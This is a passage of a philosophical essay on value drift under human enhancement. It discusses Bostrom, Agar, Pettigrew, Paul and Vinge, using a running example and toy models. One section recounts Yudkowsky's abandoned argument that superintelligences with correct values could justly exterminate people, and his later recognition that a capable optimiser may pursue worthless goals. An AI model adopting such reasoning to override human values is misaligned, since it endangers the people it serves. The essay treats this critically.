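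A person's earlier values aren't always the right standard for judging their later ones. Suppose a man grows up hating a neighbouring people, then works among them for ten years and loses his hatred. His younger self would have called this a betrayal, but hardly anyone else would say he had become worse. Value drift, meaning unchosen change that earlier selves would reject, therefore includes some improvements.

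Judging the change by the values people hold afterward has a different fault, because the change itself can produce their approval. If a drug made people love the drug above everything else, every user would be glad to have taken it, even if it had changed their values for the worse.

The two standards often agree, as when a patient asks for deep brain stimulation to stop her obsessions and is still glad of it years later. When they disagree, philosophers have looked for a standard that doesn't depend on when the judgment is made. It might be what the person would want under ideal conditions, or a truth about value that holds regardless of what anyone wants. Whether either exists is a question for metaethics, the study of what makes claims about value true, if anything does.

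### Values we can't yet appreciate

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom appeals to ideal conditions, using David Lewis's theory of value. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to human beings are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophies, and we may be equally unable to understand what posthumans would care about.
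2. Some of the ways of living outside our range may be extremely valuable.
3. On Lewis's theory, a person's values are whatever she would want to want, given full acquaintance and clear thought.
4. A posthuman way of living might pass this test for someone alive today, because of what she is already disposed to want, even though she can't yet appreciate it.
5. People can therefore explore posthuman ways of living without giving up their present values, and they ought to do so.

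If this is right, transhumanists are only asking people to look for human ideals in places that human beings can't yet reach, not to prefer posthumans to humans.

Lewis's test depends on what people want to want. An implant that only creates a craving, however strong, fails the test if its user would reject the craving on reflection. The patient who kept pressing the button on her electrode might have rejected hers.

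The theory makes value depend on each person's own dispositions, so the same posthuman life could be a value for Ruth but not for her brother Tom, even if both understood it perfectly. Vaccari objects in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that a case for making humanity posthuman has to show that posthuman lives would be better in general. He quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who told Bostrom that he needed an account on which posthuman experiences are objectively better than human ones. The objection is fair against anyone who wants the whole species to change, but it matters less if each person may decide whether to become posthuman, as Bostrom recommends.

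### Can an unknown be a reason?

Vaccari mainly objects that something unknown can't be a reason for doing anything. In his example, he has never been kite-surfing but can agree to try it because he likes flying and risk and has heard that it's safe, whereas nobody can give such reasons for a posthuman life that no human can picture. He cites Charles Rubin, who calls justifying something by appeal to the unknown an article of faith, and Agar, who compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house without seeing it.

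In Agar's example, a man who likes music may not yet enjoy Bach's Mass in B Minor. On Lewis's theory, the Mass is still among his musical values if he would want to enjoy it once he knew it well. Friends who have heard both the Mass and the songs he likes now can reasonably tell him that he would, and he can start with a shorter piece. The theory is harder to apply to a posthuman art form, because none of his friends have heard it and he would need different ears or a different brain to hear it himself.

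Still, Vaccari overstates his case, because past success with similar things can justify trying something unfamiliar. If Ruth has loved eight of the last ten novels that a friend lent her, she has a good reason to start the eleventh knowing nothing about it. But nobody has lived a posthuman life, so there is no such record to rely on. The nearest record comes from people who gained ordinary human abilities late. Few adults who learn to read seem to wish they hadn't, which is mild evidence for trying the next small increase in ability but very little evidence about what life with ten new senses would be like.

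Even a familiar ability such as empathy, in the sense of skill at reading people, can turn out badly. Vaccari discusses Cynthia, a character from an earlier book on genetics and justice, who is unusually good at understanding other people's feelings. She could have been a kind social worker, but she sells non-existent properties to vulnerable pensioners. By most people's standards, her skill made her own life no better, and it made her victims' lives much worse.

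Even if something is a value for Ruth, it doesn't follow that she should pursue it. Shared composition might pass Lewis's test, but so might novels, a quiet house and long talks with Tom, and she doesn't have enough evenings for all of them. The theory doesn't give a value she discovers through an implant priority over the values she already knows about. Bostrom notes that if Beethoven had lived in good health until now, he might have become a "rigid old grump" or reached a maturity we can barely imagine. Bostrom takes the second possibility as a reason to explore. It is a reason, but its strength depends on how likely the good outcome is and what one gives up to find out.

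### The same experiences in a different order

Lewis's test also assumes that a person would want the same thing under ideal conditions however she reached them. She may want different things depending on the route.

Ruth believes that strangers matter as much as neighbours, and also that her own people come first. Suppose that to become perfectly informed she has to learn what it is like to live through a famine and to nurse her dying father. Let *x* be her leaning between the two beliefs, positive when she favours equal treatment and negative when she favours her own people. She starts at 0. Each experience pushes *x* with strength *p*, which is +1 for the famine and −1 for nursing her father.

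If she simply added up the pushes, she would end at 0 in either order. But people tend to interpret an experience in the light of what they already think. Suppose, then, that each experience moves her two points, up if *x* + *p* is positive and down if it is negative:

- If she learns about the famine first, 0 + 1 is positive, so she moves to 2. When she then nurses her father, 2 − 1 is still positive, so she moves to 4. She concludes that every dying stranger deserves the care her father had.
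- If she nurses her father first, 0 − 1 is negative, so she moves to −2. When she then learns about the famine, −2 + 1 is still negative, so she moves to −4. She concludes that the worst thing about a famine is being unable to feed your own family.

Both versions of Ruth know the same facts and have had the same experiences, but they end up with opposite values. Neither can point out a mistake in the other without relying on her own view.

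An ideal thinker might be able to reconsider her early experiences without letting the first bias her view of the rest, and their order would then matter less. But she has to reconsider them from some starting point, and if she starts from complete neutrality, it's hard to see why any of them should move her. She might instead choose which process of reflection to trust. That seems a sensible way to live, but her present self would then be partly deciding what her values will be, and the ideal conditions would no longer provide an independent standard.

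A more cautious version of Lewis's theory would count something as a value for Ruth only if she would want to want it after nearly every reasonable course of reflection. Her daughter's health would surely count. But the theory would not settle the choice between strangers and neighbours, which is the sort of question people argue about. It would still help correct mistakes of fact, such as Ruth's belief that implants cause seizures.

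The values that emerge from a transhuman phase may depend on which enhancements arrive first. A society whose first widespread implants improve memory may notice and settle its moral conflicts before anyone can strengthen sympathy. If drugs that strengthen sympathy come first, the same people might settle the same conflicts differently. Each society would probably regard the other's values as the result of an accident.

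### Goods that depend on being human

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what human beings can now reach. In his view, some experiences and ways of living are valuable relative to a species, so human beings can rightly value them even if posthumans would be right to see no value in them. People who became posthuman would therefore lose these goods, even if their new lives were excellent by posthuman standards.

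Friendship is a plausible example. Ruth's oldest friendship depends on the two women needing each other's help, slowly finding out what the other thinks, and forgetting most of their quarrels. A being who never needed help, could inspect her friend's thoughts and remembered every insult might have little use for a friendship like that. She might have something that was better for her, but Ruth would have only weak reasons to want it.

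Agar has also argued that Bostrom's way of using Lewis's theory removes values as well as adding them. In his example, as Vaccari reports it, posthumans with a very keen sense of smell might take a refined pleasure in the scent of dog excrement. That gives us no reason to value the scent now, or to give our children such noses. The new pleasure would harm nobody, so it would matter less than what the posthumans stopped enjoying. If a better ear for structure makes simple songs sound childish, someone who comes to enjoy Bach may no longer enjoy the songs her mother used to sing.

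Agar's argument requires that value be relative, and that it be relative to species. The second assumption seems doubtful. Some human beings have never wanted close friends, and a hermit and a politician may share fewer goods than some humans share with some posthumans. If goods depend on particular abilities and needs, a posthuman could keep many human goods by keeping those abilities and needs, as an augmented Ruth could if she lived to 170 but still forgot quarrels.

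The argument also applies more to adults deciding for themselves than to parents deciding for a child. Ruth would lose something if she became posthuman, because she already loves the things that would stop mattering to her. A child who was posthuman from birth would have lost nothing. Her parents might be sad that she didn't share their pleasures, but many parents already feel this about their children.

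### Keeping what we already have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended existing goods on grounds that don't depend on species. He thought we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something more valuable. Danaher illustrates this in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* with a dog called Fido. Someone offers you another dog, Rex, and you are sure you could have an even deeper relationship with Rex, but you would have to give Fido up. Many people would keep Fido, partly because he is a good dog and partly because they have a history with him.

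This view is compatible with almost any metaethics. Fido's value might be a fact about the world, or it might come entirely from his owner's love. But the view rules out the idea that we should always replace a smaller amount of value with a larger one. By the same reasoning, Ruth could admit that a posthuman life would contain more of everything she cares about, and still decline it because she is attached to the life she has.

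Cohen thought that his conservatism counted against enhancement, but Danaher uses it to argue for prioritizing biomedical enhancement, meaning drugs, implants and other methods that act on the body or become part of it. He argues that automation already threatens the values on which people in Western societies build their lives. Work gives people skill, status, company and a way of contributing, and a guaranteed income would replace none of these. If enhancement helped people keep up with machines, it could protect those values. He imagines a hospital that buys robotic surgeons because they are more precise and never get tired. The patients may do better, but a surgeon who has spent her life mastering the work loses much of what gave her life meaning. The hospital could instead have invested in drugs to steady her hands and help her concentrate.

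Danaher is right that leaving people unaugmented won't stop their lives from changing. But augmentation, his remedy, only works if augmented surgeons can match the robots for more than a few years, and software has been improving much faster than any drug or implant. A law that reserved some operations for people would protect the surgeon's job for longer, but patients would get worse results so that she could keep her sense of purpose. Very strong augmentation might also change what she gets out of surgery. If she needed a drug that made her indifferent to everything else, she would keep her job but stop caring about the rest of her life.

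Conservatism also protects whatever values people have at the time. Danaher mentions a reviewer's puzzle about someone who already values constant change. He sets it aside because people with a conservative outlook are unlikely to hold that view, but a transhuman phase could produce a generation who do. By 2056, Ruth's friends might be deeply attached to their annual upgrades. A follower of Cohen would then try to preserve a way of life that a follower in 2026 would have tried to prevent.

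### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that many people object to enhancement simply because they prefer things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they proposed a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that raising a quantity such as intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

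Let *f*(*x*) be how well things go overall when people's average intelligence is *x*, and let *x*₀ be the present average. Anyone who objects to change in both directions is claiming that *f* has a peak at *x*₀:

*f*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *f*(*x*₀) and *f*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *f*(*x*₀),

where *d* is the size of the change. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless something had placed us at the peak. The objector may have a good explanation. Evolution might have balanced the benefits of larger brains against their costs, for example, or the transition itself might be dangerous or expensive.

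Bostrom and Ord added a story to test the explanations that appeal to transitions. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. People take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone thinks people should add more poison to keep their intelligence the same. Anyone who objected to an increase in intelligence because of the burdens or risks of bringing it about must then explain why they would let this one happen.

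The story seems to show that few people are attached to a level of intelligence as they are to a dog. Cohen's conservatism is therefore more convincing about friends, places and projects than about intelligence. Agar can answer the test more directly by accepting modest increases and arguing that the best level lies within or near the human range, because human goods fit human abilities. This is the kind of explanation the test requires, although he still has to explain at what level of ability those goods begin to diminish.

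The reversal test works much less well on values. It needs a quantity that can go up or down, and replacing novels with shared composition isn't a move in either direction. It also needs a measure of how well things go that stays the same when the quantity changes. If we use Ruth's present values as that measure, almost any change to the values she acts on will look bad, because someone who acts on her present values will usually serve them best. Agents have a reason to protect their goals on the same grounds. We should therefore expect her present values to look best, and this isn't evidence of bias. So the test supports raising people's abilities only so far as this leaves their values alone or changes them in ways we can defend on other grounds.

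### Would greater intelligence find the right values?

If some values are correct regardless of what anyone wants, a superintelligence may be a better judge of them than Ruth at either age. In 1998, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would be better than humans at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be moved by it, and better able to bring it about. He wrote that if they exterminated people, their reasons would convince any human they had upgraded to their level. He acknowledged that his argument assumed morality was a matter of truth, and that he might be disastrously wrong if it wasn't.

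In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he had once used to dismiss this possibility. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has zero value, so that case drops out of any calculation of expected value. That left only the case in which life has a meaning, and since humans hadn't found it in thousands of years, he concluded that they should build something clever enough to find it for them.

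The step about meaninglessness is sound, but the argument leaves out a possibility. Things may matter a great deal to human beings without mattering to every intelligent mind. Let *r* be the probability that there are correct values that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find and follow, and let *G* be the gain from building a superintelligence in that case. Let *q* be the probability that values depend on the kind of mind that has them, and *L* the loss if people build a superintelligence that doesn't share theirs. Nothing matters in the remaining cases, so they add zero. The expected gain is

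*rG* − *qL*.

Yudkowsky in effect set *q* to zero in his argument. If *r* is 0.6, *q* is 0.3 and the loss is three times the gain *G*, the expected value is 0.6*G* − 0.9*G*, or −0.3*G*, so someone who thought correct values were twice as likely as the alternative would still do better not to build it.

He traces his mistake to thinking of "should" as a pure force that would bind any mind able to derive it, and to assuming that this was what people mean by "right". He gave up the view slowly. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how by 2001 he was admitting that things might go otherwise while finding new justifications for the same plan. He finally saw the mistake when he pictured an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards some outcome. Such a system could be extremely good at this even if the outcome was worthless.

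Greater intelligence would lead to better values only if correct values exist independently of anyone's attitudes, more intelligent minds can discover them, and the discovery changes what those minds want. A person could accept the first two claims and still doubt the third, because someone may know that cheating pensioners is wrong and still want to do it.

Augmented people have a better chance of ending up with good values than a machine built from scratch, since most of them would begin with some wish to do the right thing. Bostrom suspects that philosophers may have failed to agree on some of the big questions because they aren't clever enough. If so, a transhuman phase might bring moral progress. The evidence for this is thin. Siblings with higher polygenic scores for intelligence tend to share some political views, but they also tend to read the same newspapers, which may explain the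 agreement.

Agreement among intelligent beings wouldn't settle the matter either, because they might agree only about means. Beings who often deal with one another will probably all discover that they benefit from keeping promises when others can see whether they do. Ruth at sixty has already discovered this, but it hasn't restored her reason for keeping promises when no one can see.

### Judging Ruth's changes

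Some changes in values can still be better or worse, even though none of these standards is secure enough to rank every change. Other people have a stake in what Ruth values, as well as her earlier and later selves. A friend who told her a secret in exchange for a promise is worse off if she breaks it, even if he never finds out. At sixty, Ruth still wants other people to keep their secret promises to her. She can want this without contradicting herself, but most people she depends on would have good reason to object. Her change about promises is for the worse unless there are correct values that favour her new attitude, which seems unlikely.

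Ruth's loss of interest in novels is a different case. At thirty, she would have been sorry to hear that she would stop caring about them, much as a child is sorry to hear that adults don't play with toys. If someone could have given her a full sense of what shared composition is like, she might or might not have wanted to want it, depending on what she thought about first. She doesn't owe it to anyone to keep reading. Her new values seem only different here, although Tom has lost the person he used to talk to about books.

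## Does it matter that the change comes in small steps?

If a surgeon had shown Ruth at thirty a full description of herself at sixty, including her indifference to promises nobody could check, and had offered to turn her into that woman overnight, she would almost certainly have refused. Instead she took a drug, then an implant, then a better implant, and had good reasons each time. Going slowly let her learn along the way and kept her close to the person she had been the year before, but it led to the same change she would have refused at thirty.

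### Surviving by degrees

Is the woman of sixty still Ruth? In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) argued that personal identity consists only of psychological and physical continuity. The psychological part includes memories, intentions and character traits that carry over time. These connections come in degrees, so a woman may have nearly all of them to herself last week but few to herself forty years ago. Parfit thought that weak connections could make a past commitment less binding. Ruth might therefore say that a younger woman made those promises, but the friend who told her his secret would probably still expect her to keep it.

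*Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, an essay on an Oxford practical ethics blog, argues that slow change is better in itself because it preserves psychological continuity. It compares two racists who both come to care equally about people of every race. One changes through years of experience and reflection, with each stage closely tied to the next. The other takes a combination of drugs and is suddenly replaced by a non-racist version of himself. Even if the two men end up exactly alike, the essay considers the second change worse, because a nearly instant enhancement is more like death and a gradual one is more like a long life. It extends the argument to superintelligence, which might improve the world so abruptly that people lost continuity with their earlier lives, even if it shared human values.

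Suppose Ruth keeps 95 per cent of her psychological connections each year and replaces the rest with new ones. After thirty years she has 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, of the original ones. The slow route adds a chain of intermediate Ruths, none of whom loses much at once, and that seems worth having. But she ends up as distant from her younger self as if an operation had cut 79 per cent of the connections in one night.

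A fast change can also leave most connections intact. An implant that doubled Ruth's memory overnight might not alter any of her plans or affections. Some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt more like themselves after brain stimulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* cites research by Strohminger and Nichols suggesting that people regard moral character as especially central to who someone is. By that standard, Ruth's slow change of mind about promises threatens her identity more than suddenly improving her memory would.

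In the 1998 exchange, Chislenko's advice was nearly the opposite of the Oxford essay's. He observed that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". His solution was to give up the idea of a fixed identity and "think of yourself as a process". This might well make the transition less frightening. But a process can go in any direction, and someone who no longer cares what she becomes has one less reason to refuse a bad implant.

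### Growing into a value

A more practical advantage of small steps is that people can try something and go back. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people couldn't make the biggest decisions of their lives by calculating the best option, but could still make them reasonably. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she advised making the break with one's old life smaller and easier to undo. For example, a couple might live together before marrying. Ruth could ask for an implant with an off switch and use it for a month before deciding.

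Agnes Callard's account of aspiration goes further, because she thinks people can help form their own new values. Someone who wants to become a lover of fine wine can't yet taste what is good about it. She has only a vague sense of its value, which she hopes to grasp better later, but this gives her a good enough reason to take her first lessons. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic". As the learner progresses, she understands better what she was after.

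Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a man called Giang who could be aspiring in this way. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care about seriousness slightly less. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, and he expects his preferences to move towards hers if he spends more time with her.

Ruth's love of shared composition might have begun this way, if she heard other people's work and wanted to understand what they enjoyed in it. But she never aspired to care less about promises. That change happened while she was focused on other things, and taking a hundred years would not have made it any more her choice.

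Giang also has Gail to imitate. Russell Blackford (2021) points out in *Destiny and Desire* that the first radically enhanced people would have no such model, whereas medical students can watch doctors at work and prospective parents know other parents. Borrowing Callard's terms, he says that radical enhancement is for now more of an adventure than an aspiration, like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but much riskier. He recommends approaching it through moderate enhancements, stopping along the way to take stock and decide whether to continue.

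I think this is the best argument for small steps, because a gradual transhuman phase would produce the missing models. Before getting a joint implant, Ruth could spend time with a colleague who had used one for five years. No such colleague would exist if the first joint implant were also the first augmentation of any kind and changed everything about its user at once.

### Gandhi and the pills

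Small steps are dangerous because each one can change the person who decides about the next. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. The next offer is a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and the money might save lives. When he gets the same offer again, he is already slightly less reluctant to kill.

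The original Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills, because he is sure he would remain a pacifist at 95 per cent of his present reluctance but not below that. By the time he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95 per cent. He cares a little less about pacifism, and 90 per cent now seems acceptable. If he is always willing to go 5 per cent further, he ends up as the murderer he refused to become, although nobody deceived him and each choice made sense to him at the time.

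Alexander's remedy is to fix a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. After the fifth pill, at 95 per cent, he will want to move the limit to 90, so the friend has to ignore him.

The limit works better if it falls at a Schelling point, a place that stands out enough for people to settle on it. Alexander gives the example of a computer game he means to stop playing at midnight. Ten past twelve would be nearly as good a time to stop, but if he plays past midnight, he has no obvious reason to stop at ten past. By the same logic, Ruth would find it easier to keep a rule against any implant that acts on motivation than a rule against becoming more than 5 per cent less loyal, because nobody could measure that change.

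Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, compares several ways of dealing with temptation, and three of them apply to Gandhi:

- He can predict what he will do later and choose with that in mind. If he expects to take every pill once he starts, he takes none, and loses five million dollars that he could have had safely.
- He can bind himself, as with the friend. He then gets the five million, less whatever the arrangement costs.
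- He can make a plan and simply stick to it. Pettigrew objects that a general rule of this kind would make it irrational ever to act on new preferences, and would give "the dead hand of the past" too tight a grip.

Binding your future self raises a similar worry. Pettigrew's book describes Fernando, whose pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires, he will prefer to give the money to his children. It's hard to see why his younger self's preference should always prevail. If Ruth at thirty had forbidden herself any implant that connected her to other people, she would have protected her evenings with novels and never discovered the music.

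### Drift and correction

Gandhi knows what each pill does, whereas an augmentation could change someone's values by accident, in either direction, and by too little to notice. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, can show how such changes might add up.

Let *x*ₜ be how far the strength of one of Ruth's values has moved from its starting point after *t* steps. Each step shifts it by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of *x* is

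0.1 × √100 = 1.0.

A single leap with a standard deviation of 1.0 would do the same. So would 400 steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, since 0.05 × √400 is also 1.0.

Now suppose that something corrects a tenth of the accumulated deviation at every step, so that

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is the random shift. This is the equation used earlier for cultural drift, with *k* = 0.1. The spread settles at 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.23, however many steps follow. To keep the spread that low over 100 steps without any correction, Ruth would have to make each step less than a quarter as large.

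Being able to correct a change matters more than the size of the steps. Small steps help mainly by leaving time between them for someone to notice a change and correct it. If the maker of Ruth's implant installed a hundred tiny updates in one week, she would have no more chance to correct them than if it had installed one large update.

But this assumes that whoever corrects Ruth always pulls her back towards the same point. If she corrects herself, her idea of where she ought to be will shift as she changes. Suppose her standard moves a tenth of the way towards her current value at every step, while she still corrects a tenth of the gap between the two. The table shows the resulting spread.

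| Correction | After 100 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Towards a fixed standard | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Towards a standard that follows her | 0.53 | 1.02 |

If Ruth's standard moves, she drifts more slowly but never stops. She may not notice, because she is always fairly close to where she currently thinks she should be.

Someone else could keep the standard for Ruth. Tom is unaugmented, but after thirty years among augmented people his standards have probably changed too. A letter Ruth wrote at thirty would stay the same, but she could ignore it. The friend she might appoint before an operation could stop the next one if she gave him that power in writing and he was stubborn enough to use it.

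A fixed standard would also preserve its mistakes. The man who lost his hatred of a neighbouring people would have got it back. Blackford notes that if our ancestors had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial. The corrector would do better to ask for reasons. Before each new step, Ruth could have to explain how she had changed since the last one to a friend who hadn't taken it. If she now cared less about promises, her friend might accept the change if she could say what she had learned that caused it, but could ask her to wait if she could say only that she no longer felt strongly about them.

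### Choosing what you can't imagine

All this assumes that Ruth can judge in advance whether a step would be good for her. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that for some choices nobody can do this by imagining the result. Her main example is having a first child, and she explains it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves the room, so she can't tell beforehand whether it will delight or frighten her.

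Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something that you could learn only by having it. It is personally transformative if it deeply changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. This causes trouble for the standard method of rational choice, which gives each possible outcome a value *u*ᵢ and a probability *p*ᵢ and picks the act with the highest

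*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ.

If the outcome is a life unlike anything you know, you have no value to assign to *u*. Even if you had one, you could ask whether it should reflect what you care about now or what you will care about afterwards.

Small steps do help with the missing *u*. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that an unfamiliar experience is often similar enough to familiar ones to give us partial knowledge of it, which may be enough for a rational choice. Ruth's second implant is much like her first. An entirely new sense would be harder to judge this way, because she might have no similar experience to draw on.

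Someone can know the next step, though, without knowing where the steps lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses love as an example. Having coffee with a new acquaintance, and then dinner, doesn't transform anyone. Yet decades later, the two people may realise that they could never have imagined the bond they now have, or how much it has changed them.

Friends who are further along may not settle the question either. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. They may be right, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. Ruth's colleague with the joint implant is a more useful guide only if he can still remember, and take seriously, what he cared about before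 he had it.

### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes a way to make decisions when your values will change. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, who may value things differently, and says that the self making the decision should use a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. In his example, Aneri has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. With her present values she would find police work frustrating, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace. If she joined, she would gradually come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

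With invented numbers, let police work be worth 3 by her present values and 8 by her later ones, and let conservation, which wouldn't change her, be worth 7. If *w* is the weight on her present self, then:

- with *w* = 0.5, police work scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5, and she should choose conservation;
- with *w* = 0.1, it scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5, and she should join the police.

The method makes it clear that Aneri has to decide how much her later self should count. It doesn't determine the answer, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to setting the weights. Paul has raised two further objections. One is that the method treats your future self like another person whose wishes you have to balance against yours, when the difficulty was how to see that self as you. The other is that it needs a common scale. Aneri's later 8 has to mean the same amount of value as an 8 would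 now, and it isn't obvious how anyone could check.

For augmentation, I worry most about the weights. If Ruth expects to live to 170, most of her selves are in the future, and equal weights would let them outvote her present self. Any change that made her later selves very contented would then pass easily, even if it worked by destroying what she cares about now. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad the government did it, but this hardly justifies its methods. Pettigrew has tried to use his weighted average to build a better test of such interventions than later approval alone.

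### One large choice or many small ones

Would it help Ruth to split the choice? Suppose that at any stage she values a change of size *d* in herself at

2*d* − *d*².

The first term is her gain in new abilities, and the second is her dislike of turning into a stranger, which grows faster than the change does. A leap of size 3 is worth 6 − 9 = −3, so she refuses it. A step of size 1 is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so she takes it. She then measures each new step from where she now stands, so the second and third steps are also worth 1 each, and she takes them too. After three steps she has made the same change she refused as a single leap, although by her original values she should have stopped after the first step.

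Splitting the choice into small steps therefore solves one half of Paul's problem but makes the other harder to notice. Ruth knows more about each step than she could have known about the leap, but she judges each one by the values the previous step left her with. She would do better to treat the series as a single choice and ask at the start where it is likely to end. Since she can't know that, she also needs to compare herself at a few set times with who she was at the start, not just with who she was a year earlier. She shouldn't do this alone, because at sixty she might find her old letter about keeping promises touching but naive, while the friend who told her his secret thought it was exactly right.

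## Could unaugmented people understand a posthuman world?

Tom refused every augmentation, so he has to understand the posthuman world with the brain he was born with. He could probably predict a fair amount of what posthumans do, and follow some of their reasoning if they taught him. But much of what he learned would come too late to be useful, and he might never know what their lives feel like to them. Vinge was considerably more pessimistic about how much someone like Tom could understand.

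### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that his critics quoted in 1998, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". His best-known argument for this is an analogy that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If you brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain to him in a day or two how the world worked, but a goldfish would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would leave people in the goldfish's position, unlike past progress, which they could have had explained to them as Twain could. He used the goldfish again in 2008, in an interview with Orban also titled *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, and said he believed more strongly than most people that nobody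 could see past the singularity.

Twain only lacks information, whereas the goldfish can't do anything with the information you give it. Which of them Tom resembles depends partly on what "understand" means, and it can mean at least four things:

- Predicting behaviour: Tom knows that his niece will be annoyed if he is late.
- Explaining how something works: he can say how a refrigerator moves heat into the kitchen.
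- Following a particular piece of reasoning: he can go through the proof that there is no largest prime number and see why each step follows.
- Knowing what an experience is like: he knows the taste of coffee, as Mary in her black-and-white room did not know red.

Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A dog's owner may predict its behaviour very well and not know what a lamp-post smells like to the dog. The people who answered Vinge in the exchange Hanson organised had different kinds in mind, so several of them could be right without Vinge being entirely wrong.

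### What Tom could predict

In the list debate among Finney and colleagues, Finney started with a version of the analogy in which people are insects. He granted that an insect probably understands nothing in our sense, but said it has a built-in model of the world, which it uses to find flowers, flee threats and know when to rest. With this model, insects cope with people rather well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including us, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well around us without any idea of what we are doing. By the same reasoning, Tom might predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that affected him while knowing almost nothing of posthumans' thoughts.

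Finney's examples are the insects that survived. A butterfly can't predict that a farmer will plough up its meadow or that a chemist will invent a new insecticide, and either matters more to it than a child with a net. Insects also adapted to people over many generations, as those that predicted people badly died, whereas Tom would have to predict beings who might change their habits every month.

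Bostrom thought people could understand a posthuman world better than insects understand ours, because people can reason about goals. He pointed out that someone who believed the singularity's outcome was completely unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well. That is a reason to hope the belief is false, but it isn't evidence against it. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behavior, and could predict more if they knew what values the founders had passed on.

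An unaugmented person can't predict a strong chess program's moves, or they would play as well as it does. But they can be nearly certain that it will beat them, because they know that the program is designed to win and plays well. To make the same kind of prediction about posthumans, they would have to know what posthumans wanted and whether economics applied to such beings. In 1998, Yudkowsky doubted that there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent.

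Even when we know a goal, we may find it hard to picture the result. Bostrom asked what the universe would look like if something arranged it to contain as much pleasure as possible, and what that pleasure would feel like. He conceded that, in what they feel, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. On his view, then, Tom could to some extent predict posthumans and explain what they are doing, but might not understand what they experience.

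Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who also took part, asked what would be impossible for any mind. He said that predicting something only means giving some futures a higher probability than others, as people did before the 1996 American presidential election. Physics already rules out a good deal. For example, signals almost certainly can't travel faster than light, however intelligent the sender. Existing theories may also imply limits that nobody has noticed yet. Physicists realised only in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, though the proof uses only physics they had known since the 1920s.

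Nielsen's other source of limits was complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem. For some problems the work grows exponentially with size, so greater speed helps little. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. A posthuman who can do a million times as many steps as Tom's computer in the same time can solve problems only 20 units larger, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If the computer can manage size 50, the posthuman can manage 70.

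Limits of this kind, such as the speed of light, will still hold even if nobody understands anything else about posthumans. But these limits allow an enormous range of behavior, so knowing them would do little to help unaugmented people understand posthumans. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that anyone could say much about the politics or economy of posthumans.

### Enough time and enough paper

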